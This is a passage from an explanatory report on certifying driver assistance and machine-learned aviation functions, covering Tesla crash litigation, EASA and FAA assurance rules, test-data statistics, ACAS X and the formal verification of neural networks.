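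In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In September 2026 a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths from federal filings that remain partly redacted. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

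An override can also cause a crash. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden the driver assistance by fully pressing the accelerator before the car hit a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The most important court case concerns a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee bent down to find a dropped phone while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury held McGee mostly responsible but did not accept that his duty to supervise the car cleared Tesla. It assigned the company 33 percent of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about 243 million dollars.

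In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla has appealed. Three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to cancel the award or reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026).

Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one over a pedestrian killed by a car using FSD (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*) and one over a 2023 Autopilot crash into a fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that buyers who say Tesla misled them about self-driving cannot sue as a class, according to *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026).

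### Can a human supervisor count as a safety measure?

A supervisor helps only if they notice a problem, understand it and correct it in time. Better automation can make noticing harder. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its driver catches 99 percent of them, so that one gets through every 100,000 kilometres. If the manufacturer makes errors a hundred times rarer, but the driver relaxes and catches only 70 percent, one gets through every 333,000 kilometres, which is only about a threefold improvement.

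EASA's rule for airliner cockpits, CS 25.1302, requires equipment to give pilots the information they need, behave predictably and let them intervene in a way that suits the task. This supports relying on a pilot to take over after a clear warning, but gives much less support for doing so when the guidance is slightly wrong and nothing alerts the pilot to the error.

A neural network can be wrong without any warning, so a manufacturer that wants certification credit for pilots supervising the camera-based landing function should measure how often they catch silent errors after many uneventful landings. Measuring how quickly pilots take over when asked does not show how often they notice errors on their own.

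Airliners also have a second pilot to check the first. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests, and eventually having only one pilot for the whole flight. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the cruise arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The risks it identified included pilot incapacitation, drowsiness, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checking.

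Straub expects automation to eventually reduce crew sizes on larger aircraft. A system like Autoland could handle pilot incapacitation, since it can land without a pilot. It would not replace the cross-check between pilots, because a pilot who is awake but mistaken can still answer its prompts and switch it off.

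## Specify a learned vision function and the data behind it

Garmin's Autoland depends on a satellite signal and a published approach. A camera needs neither, so a camera-based landing function could work when the signal is jammed or at an airport without an ILS. Engineers have to specify what a network for this function should do before anyone trains it.

The top-level requirement is to estimate, ten times a second and to a stated accuracy, how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline and the glide path. For ordinary software, engineers would refine this into low-level requirements. They might begin by describing a runway as a dark surface with white stripes, between two long straight edges that converge in the distance. But concrete runways are pale, snow hides the stripes, and a wet runway under a low sun can look brighter than its paint. Taxiways also have two long straight edges.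 Each exception needs another rule, and the rules soon contradict one another.

Training a network on labelled examples avoids these rules but leaves no low-level requirements. Engineers instead specify the conditions in which the network must work, the data that represent those conditions, the errors they can accept, and a test on data not used in training.

### Conditions and data

The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions. For a clear-weather version of the landing function, it might include these:

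| Condition | Range in the ODD | Images the data must include |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 km to touchdown | Every stage of the approach |
| Light | Daylight, including low sun | Sun ahead, behind and to each side |
| Visibility | At least 5 km | Haze and light rain near the limit |
| Runway | Paved, 30–60 m wide, with painted markings | Wet surfaces, worn paint, patches and tyre marks |
| Surroundings | Any | Parallel taxiways and roads |
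| Camera | Up to a tenth of the lens dirty | Insects, water drops and scratches |

If engineers divide each condition into four bands, the bands combine in 4,096 ways, and ten approaches for each combination would total about 41,000. Some combinations rarely occur, so the engineers also have to estimate how often each one does. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats a careful description of these frequencies as a key part of defining the ODD.

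The frequency of each condition matters because a network can have a low overall error rate and still fail often in one condition. Suppose low sun occurs in 5 percent of approaches, and the network fails on a fifth of those and on no others. Its overall failure rate is 1 percent. On a test set where only 1 percent of approaches have low sun, its failure rate would be 0.2 percent.

Each image also needs a label with the runway's true position. Engineers can calculate it from surveyed runway coordinates and the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. But if the camera's mount is twisted by a tenth of a degree, every such label is about 5 metres off at a distance of 3 km. The network will learn the error, and a test with the same camera will not reveal it because the test labels contain the same error.

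### Error limits and separate test data

Engineers can derive the accuracy requirement from how much touchdown scatter the landing allows. In the earlier touchdown calculation, the sideways scatter could have a standard deviation of at most 3.3 metres. If wind and the control law account for 2.5 metres, the camera can add about 2.1 metres, because the squares of independent errors' standard deviations add. A camera 4,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree view covers about 0.8 metres per pixel at 3 km, so 2.1 metres is less than three pixels at that distance.

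The specification needs separate limits for small errors, gross errors and failures to find the runway, because a low average error does not rule out gross errors. A network that mistakes a taxiway 150 metres away for the runway in one image out of 1,000, and is otherwise perfect, has an average error of only 15 centimetres.

If engineers split the data by shuffling all the images and setting aside 10% for testing, many test images will come from a tenth of a second before or after a training image. The network can then score well by memorising particular landing approaches. To test whether it works at unfamiliar airports, engineers have to keep all images of some airports out of the training data.

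### The W-shaped process, step by step

Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted this for machine learning in two joint projects, the first of which used a visual landing system as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a W. The first V ends with a trained network that has passed its tests on the development computers, and the second ends with the version that runs on the aircraft.

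For the landing camera, the steps would be:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers assign part of the landing function to the network and write its ODD and error limits.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and process images, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the measures of success, the candidate network designs, the method for selecting among them, and the hardware and software for training.
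4. **Training.** They train the candidates, compare them on the validation set, adjust them and repeat until they have one network.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run that network on the test set, estimate how well it will do on new images, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which may store each weight with fewer digits.
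7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They measure running time, memory use and accuracy on the aircraft's computer, since the conversion may have changed the results.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that each data set was complete and representative, and that the team used it correctly throughout.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the whole landing system against its original requirements.

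Engineers can easily spoil the fifth step by retraining the network when they dislike the test result and testing it again on the same images, which gradually fits the network to the test. Cima and colleagues allow engineers to test several models on one set but warn that they must control the practice carefully.

All this serves what EASA calls learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the network meets its requirements and performs adequately on new and slightly altered inputs. Traceability takes a different form for a learned network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) says the records should let an auditor trace each version of a network through its training runs to the raw data. If the network misreads wet runways, the auditor can check whether the training set contained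 any.

The W-shaped development process has no service record comparable to DO-178C's. Daedalean also had a commercial interest in the process because the company was seeking certification for its own product. EASA states in a disclaimer that its joint work with Daedalean should not create any expectation of approval.

### How many images a test needs

An error rate on test images is only an estimate of the error rate in service. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent images, n, that is enough to bring the estimate within a margin ε of the true rate, with at most a probability δ of falling outside it:

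n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 99.9 percent confidence (δ = 0.001), this gives 7.6 ÷ 0.0002, or about 38,000 images. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many, or about 3.8 million. If engineers test 100 candidate networks on the same images and want the guarantee to hold for all of them, they must divide δ by 100, which raises the requirement from 38,000 images to about 61,000.

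The formula works for any network, however complicated, but the test images must be independent and must occur in the same proportions as in service. Video frames are not independent, because if the sun dazzles the camera in one frame, it will probably dazzle it in the next. An approach from 3 km at 140 knots takes 42 seconds and produces about 420 images at ten per second, so 90 approaches would supply 38,000 images. In the worst case, though, each approach counts as only one independent image, and the manufacturer needs 38,000 approaches.

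A hundred airliners with recording cameras, each landing five times a day, could collect that many in 76 days. But if they served only 50 airports, the test would be weak evidence of how the function performs at other airports.

Aerospace Testing International reported in 2023 that Daedalean had collected 1.2 million images of other aircraft, from about 7,000 encounters. Even if the company had kept them all for testing, the margin at 99.9 percent confidence would depend on what counts as independent:

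| Independent unit | Number | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1.2 million | 0.18 percentage points |
| Encounter | 7,000 | 2.3 percentage points |

Evidence from landings is scarcer. The FAA evaluated camera guidance as a backup for satellite navigation in 18 landings over two flights in Florida. Even 18 successful landings would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 15 percent. Two flights also cover very little of the weather in an operational design domain (ODD).

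### From image errors to landing failures

The safety target is set per landing, but the test measures errors per image, so one must be converted to the other. Pai's paper works through the conversion for a simpler system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign, so a missing warning is a minor failure.

The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight because of the network. With an average of two signs per flight, that leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, the chance of exactly i misses is

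C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Adding the results for i from 7 to 12 gives the chance of failure. It reaches the limit when p is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which gives a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. To check that the network meets it, Pai takes half the gap between 10 and 12.4 percent as the margin in Hoeffding's formula and arrives at 26,393 independent images.

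Engineers normally leave software mistakes out of fault trees. Pai includes the network because the images it misreads arrive with some frequency, so its wrong answers also occur at some rate. This justifies using a rate, but the rate is valid only for the mix of images in the operational design domain (ODD).

Suppose the landing camera uses the same vote, and the guidance goes wrong only if at least seven of 12 consecutive position estimates are badly wrong. The limit in fog is 10⁻⁹ per landing.

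| Assumption | Failure rate for one set of 12 images |
|---|---|
| Each image is badly wrong 2 percent of the time, independently | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The same, but one landing in a million has a scene that the network misreads in every image | 10⁻⁶ |
| All 12 images are right or wrong together | 2 × 10⁻² |

Under the first assumption, a network that is badly wrong in one image out of 50 would meet a target of one in a billion. This result is not credible, because at ten images a second the 12 images span about a second, in which the aircraft moves less than 90 metres and the view hardly changes. Misleading fresh tarmac on a single runway could make the assumption false.

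Pai's calculation also assumes that the images are independent, and it leaves out false alarms and similar-looking signs. Pai describes it as an initial method and leaves full validation to future work. For a landing camera, engineers would do better to measure failures over whole approaches and use the image error rate mainly to compare networks during development.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

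EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, and a landing camera could belong to any of them depending on its use.

| Level | Relationship with people | Landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions | Records approaches for later analysis |
| 1 | Assists a person | Displays the runway's position while the pilot flies |
| 2 | Cooperates with a person, and may act under supervision | Steers through the autopilot while pilots supervise |
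| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands an aircraft with nobody able to take over |

Unlike design assurance levels (DALs), these levels do not measure how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 1 display could still cause a catastrophe if pilots in fog had nothing else to follow.

For now, EASA handles projects individually, using special conditions based on its concept papers. The current paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance, although the agency can refer to it in a certification project. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will at first accept only learned components that were trained on labelled examples before entering service, and none at DAL A or B.

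The EU is preparing binding rules, and in November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. The proposal follows from the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as data governance and human oversight. A manufacturer would therefore meet those requirements through aviation certification.

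Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which would adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported that this second proposal was planned for 2026.

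EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and facts). The paper is still labelled as a proposal.

### The FAA's first agreed method

The best-known case under the FAA's project-by-project approach is a function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a function at DAL D because the pilots can ignore a poor recommendation.

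Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as evidence that existing procedures can handle a neural network. The evidence covers only DAL D, where the DO-178C objectives that networks cannot meet do not apply. They also report only that the FAA agreed to the method, not that it approved a product.

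### Where Europe and the United States differ

Under the European approach, companies learn early what evidence they will probably need, though regulators may set procedures before anyone has used them on a product in service. The FAA ties its demands to a real system, but one company's issue paper gives little certainty to the next company with a different function.

They also disagree about evidence. EASA's objectives cover the whole learning process, while the FAA is concerned that the planned industry standard says too much about process and too little about the finished network. In technical meetings, the FAA has asked companies to set requirements for:

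- how closely the network's outputs match the correct ones
- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- its expected error on new data
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

A landing camera needs both process records and measurements of the finished network. Process records can show that somebody trained the network on the test images, which measurements cannot reveal. Measurements are needed because a team can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a network that fails on wet runways, and only measurements would reveal that failure.

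In practice the two authorities have set similar limits. Both want networks that stay fixed in service and want to start with functions whose failure does little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, companies may have to certify everything twice. They work for companies that would bear that cost, but their concern is reasonable because airliners sold in one market usually fly in the other. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the authorities agreed in June 2026 that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation.

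### A draft standard that stops at level C

SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing the standard most likely to become the common process. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It defines a single unit, called a machine learning constituent, that consists of one or more networks and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For the landing camera, this would include the program that corrects the image and the one that combines successive estimates. Once the network has passed its tests, DO-178C still governs the code that runs it.

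The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks up to DAL C that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It excludes information security and human factors. A second issue would add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

The standard's publication has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the standard is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The authorities would then have to recognise it before companies could rely on it to show compliance.

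The limit at level C rules out a network whose error could cause a catastrophe by itself, but not necessarily every learned part in an automatic landing system. Under ARP4754B's rule for independent parts, a manufacturer could try to pair a level C network with a conventional level A check. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a network does not qualify for a lower level just because it is part of a larger system.

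### PilotEye's missed dates

No authority appears to have certified a neural network that interprets camera images for pilots. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X differs because it looks up its advice in tables computed in advance from a model of aircraft encounters.

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the US avionics company Avidyne, seemed likely to be the first product. It uses cameras to detect other aircraft, including gliders and drones that transmit no position, and shows them on a cockpit display. It can detect a small Cessna at about 3.2 km. If two light aircraft approach head-on at 100 knots each, that gives the pilot about 31 seconds before they meet. PilotEye is a Level 1 system at DAL C, far less critical than an automatic landing in fog.

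Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. Daedalean's *The vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit* (2022) announced a launch in 2023. In May 2023 Avidyne's founder, Dan Schwinn, still expected certification that year but told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty made the date uncertain. By June 2025 the target was the end of 2025, according to AIN's promotional article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025).

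By then, PilotEye had passed two of its four certification audits, and the third was due to start that summer. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* that this project was the first to begin testing the new assurance concepts in practice. The FAA and EASA were also following each other's work to stay aligned. The missed dates show that the companies' forecasts were unreliable, even for a system that only advises the pilot. They do not by themselves show that the network performs badly, because untested concepts and coordination between regulators would both slow a first application.

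In August 2025 Destinus, a European drone and missile developer, announced that it would buy Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft. The end-of-2025 target has passed, and neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have announced a certificate for PilotEye.

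## Verify a trained neural network

Tests on sample images estimate how often a network is wrong. For a network with only a few inputs, engineers can sometimes prove that it never makes a specified error when its inputs are within a specified range. Much of the research on such proofs uses collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, because these networks take only a handful of numbers as inputs, such as distance and speed.

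### From hand-written rules to a table of advice

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on the two aircraft that collided over Überlingen, follows rules that people wrote. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the main ones. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough.

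Many other rules deal with noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once. An expert told the Flight Safety Foundation that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode". The rules also had gaps. Over Überlingen, TCAS kept issuing descend commands to the Boeing's crew after the Tupolev had begun descending too. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that handling unexpected behaviour in general requires a different design.

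ACAS X replaces most of the rules in TCAS, its predecessor, with a calculation. Its designers supply a model that gives the probability of each way the two aircraft might move in the next second. They also assign penalties: a very large one for a near collision, a small one for an alert, and others for reversing or strengthening earlier advice. A computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every situation and stores it in a table.

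The method, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment the aircraft would meet and works backwards. A small example has two positions, "same height" and "apart". Aircraft that are at the same height when they meet collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. An alert carries a penalty of 100. Aircraft at the same height have a 50 percent chance of drifting apart in one step without an alert, and a 90 percent chance with an alert advising a climb. Aircraft that are already apart have a 1 percent chance of returning to the same height, with or without an alert.

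| Steps left | Position | Expected cost of no alert | Expected cost of "climb" | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same height | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 200 | Climb |
| 1 | Apart | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 100 + 10 = 110 | No alert |
| 2 | Same height | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 10 = 105 | 100 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 129 | No alert |
| 2 | Apart | 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 10 ≈ 12 | 100 + 12 = 112 | No alert |

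The rows for two steps use the lowest costs from the rows for one step, so the computer doesn't have to list every possible path. With two steps left and the aircraft at the same height, the best choice is to wait, because they may separate on their own and there is still time to climb if they don't. If a collision cost 10,000 instead, waiting would cost 600 and climbing 300, so the best choice would be to climb immediately.

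The real system shows the same kind of delay when two aircraft are at nearly the same height. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. In 2012, its model had up to 10 million states. A desktop computer took about ten minutes to produce the table, which filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates both aircraft's positions once a second and looks up the advice in the table, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate.

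Although the FAA counts ACAS X as learned AI, anyone with the model and the cost function can recompute any entry in its table. But this check does not protect against a bad model. The 2012 version issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways because its designers had not modelled those approaches explicitly.

### An approved system that airlines do not yet use

The designers replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS, generated others from statistical models of US airspace, and added rare, difficult cases. After each of six rounds, they adjusted the system and tested it again. In these simulations, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47 percent compared with TCAS and issued 40 percent fewer alerts. The Air Current gives later figures of 20 percent less risk and 65 percent fewer nuisance alerts. Nuisance alerts may lead pilots to distrust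 the system, and only about two-thirds of pilots comply with TCAS instructions to climb or descend.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues also checked the advice mathematically. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they worked out the positions from which a given piece of advice is safe and found cases where an early version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. Such results depend on how the other aircraft is assumed to move. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) write that existing analyses had severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres.

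According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, RTCA finished the standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in September 2018. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020. In the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard (2023) explains that missing or incorrect advice is a hazardous failure, so manufacturers must develop the relevant software to level B. The FAA tolerates a higher probability of this failure than it usually does for hazardous failures because pilots and controllers also look out for traffic.

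By September 2023 nobody had applied for certification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed airliners in Europe to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. But in 2026 The Air Current reported that the FAA had not yet certified a commercial version, and AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported that no airline in Europe was using it. A product manager at the supplier ACSS told AIN that airlines would probably not get it until sometime between 2035 and 2040, because the FAA will require it only on entirely new aircraft types.

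Congress may bring that date forward. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and the NTSB later recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing airliners. But the present version would not have advised the airliner's crew to climb or descend, because, like TCAS, it gives no such advice below 1,000 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. The NTSB also asked the FAA to study lowering that limit.

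### Squeezing a table into a network

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can also advise turns. To choose a turn, the system needs the other aircraft's direction and heading, and each added variable multiplies the size of the table by the number of values that variable can take. The turn table in an early prototype took about 2 gigabytes, too much for many certified flight computers.

In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained 45 neural networks, which together need about 3 megabytes, to reproduce the prototype's table. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five options: no alert, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system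 chooses the option with the lowest score.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that this compression loses information. Engineers can compare a network with the table at every entry, but the aircraft will usually be somewhere between entries, where there are infinitely many points and engineers can test only some of them.

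### A proof for two neurons

A proof about a network covers every input in a region at once. Engineers state a property, such as "for every input in this region, the network issues an alert". A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

An example network has two inputs, distance and closing speed, each scaled from 0 to 1. It has two ReLU neurons, which replace a negative sum with zero.

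first neuron = ReLU(speed − distance)

second neuron = ReLU(distance + speed − 1)

output = first neuron − second neuron

A positive output means an alert. The property to verify is that the network issues an alert whenever distance is at most 0.4 and speed is at least 0.7. The verifier calculates the smallest and largest values each part of the network could take.

| | Speed 0.7 to 1 | Speed 0.7 to 0.85 | Speed 0.85 to 1 |
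|---|---|---|---|
| Speed − distance | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.85 | 0.45 to 1 |
| First neuron | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.85 | 0.45 to 1 |
| Distance + speed − 1 | −0.3 to 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.25 | −0.15 to 0.4 |
| Second neuron | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Output | −0.1 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.85 | 0.05 to 1 |

The bounds for the whole region include negative outputs, so they don't prove the property. They are too pessimistic because they combine the first neuron's lowest value, which occurs only at a speed of 0.7, with the second neuron's highest, which occurs only at a speed of 1. When the verifier splits the region in half and calculates new bounds for each half, they show that the output is at least 0.05 in both, which proves the property.

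The property would be false if the engineers extended it to distances up to 0.6. At a distance of 0.6 and a speed of 1, the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the network issues no alert. The verifier would return this counterexample, and the engineers could retrain the network or restrict its use.

### From Reluplex to the competitions

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons. A neuron is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear formulas that a standard algorithm can handle. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, far too many to try one by one.

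In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for solving linear problems. It starts without deciding which neurons are on, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for the neurons that require it. This let Katz and colleagues prove properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

One property requires that "no alert" not have the best score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving at more than 950 feet per second. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in a total of about eight hours. It found a counterexample to another property and ran out of time on some tasks.

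The proof rules out an absurd answer in one situation, but does not show that the drone avoids other aircraft. In that situation, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so no turn could prevent the collision.

Verifiers have since become much faster. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, gives each program the same tasks with a time limit. The ACAS Xu set has 186 tasks with a limit of just under two minutes each. The best programs solve all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The program α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2025. It replaces simple intervals with linear bounds that track how neurons depend on the same inputs, and examines many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

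The competition has also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change, and entrants propose many of the competition's tasks, so the share of tasks that verifiers solve is a poor guide to how well they would work on a product.

Research on small images better illustrates the difficulty. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2023) trained networks specifically to make proofs easier, then tried to prove for each 32-by-32-pixel test image that no slight change to its pixels could alter a correct answer.

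| Allowed change in each pixel's brightness | Test images with a correct answer and a proof |
|---|---|
| Just under 1 percent of the full range | About 63 percent |
| About 3 percent of the full range | About 35 percent |

The training also had a cost. The network in the second row classified only about 53 percent of unaltered images correctly.

### What the proofs leave out

A verifier needs a region defined in terms of the network's inputs. For ACAS Xu, that region could be "an intruder less than 1,800 feet ahead". The landing camera's inputs are millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations make up "every image containing a runway". Engineers can state, and perhaps prove, that a small change in brightness moves the estimated runway position by less than a metre in one image. That proof does not cover other images, so engineers still need statistical tests for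 evidence about the whole operational design domain.

Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and a few other numbers, then fed its output into the steering network. The combined network had few enough inputs for a verifier to handle. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to wet runways if the generator never produces images of them.

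Proofs about a single answer also don't cover what happens over time. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) studied the ACAS Xu prototype networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight, all of which favoured the networks. They still found starting positions from which the drone followed the advice and collided. Reluplex had proved several properties of these same networks. To rule out such collisions, engineers have to analyse the whole loop, with methods such as the reachable sets described earlier for control laws.

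Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers store a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) used such errors to construct images that networks misclassified even though a verifier had certified that no such image existed. A property that holds with a margin of 0.05 is fairly safe from rounding errors, unlike one that holds by only a billionth.

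Verifiers can also have bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a correct one. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues (2024) built networks with hidden counterexamples to the properties being checked, and some established verifiers still reported those properties as proved. A manufacturer that wanted to replace tests with such a proof would therefore have to qualify the verifier.

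### Does the aircraft run the same network?

After training, developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and the conversion can change its outputs. Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory, have worked on this problem using a network that estimates a helicopter's weight.

Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight in flight, so operators use a pessimistic figure based on the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help predict when parts wear out. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* describes a network that estimates the weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, height and engine power, taken twice a second during takeoff. The team assumed the function would be level C.

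One approach is to allow small differences and calculate how large they may be. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) consider an implementation faithful if it still meets every performance requirement that the trained network met. For an earlier version of the weight estimator, the tightest requirement was an R² of 0.83, and the trained network scored 0.841. R² measures how much of the variation in weight the network explains. From this margin, they calculated that the installed network's output could differ from the trained network's by at most 0.008.

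They then compared outputs on 4,288 samples, using different number formats.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer significant digits (bfloat16) | 0.02 | No |
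| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Only the version in the first row ran on avionics hardware; the others ran on a server. The differences are the largest in the samples, and an unusual takeoff could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues leave proving an upper limit to future work.

The later weight-estimator project had a stricter requirement that the installed network's output match the trained network's to the last bit. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format met it on the test data. The ninth failed because it used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. With three significant digits, for example, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the computer rounds after the multiplication, but 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. Disabling the instruction with a stricter compiler setting restored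 the match.

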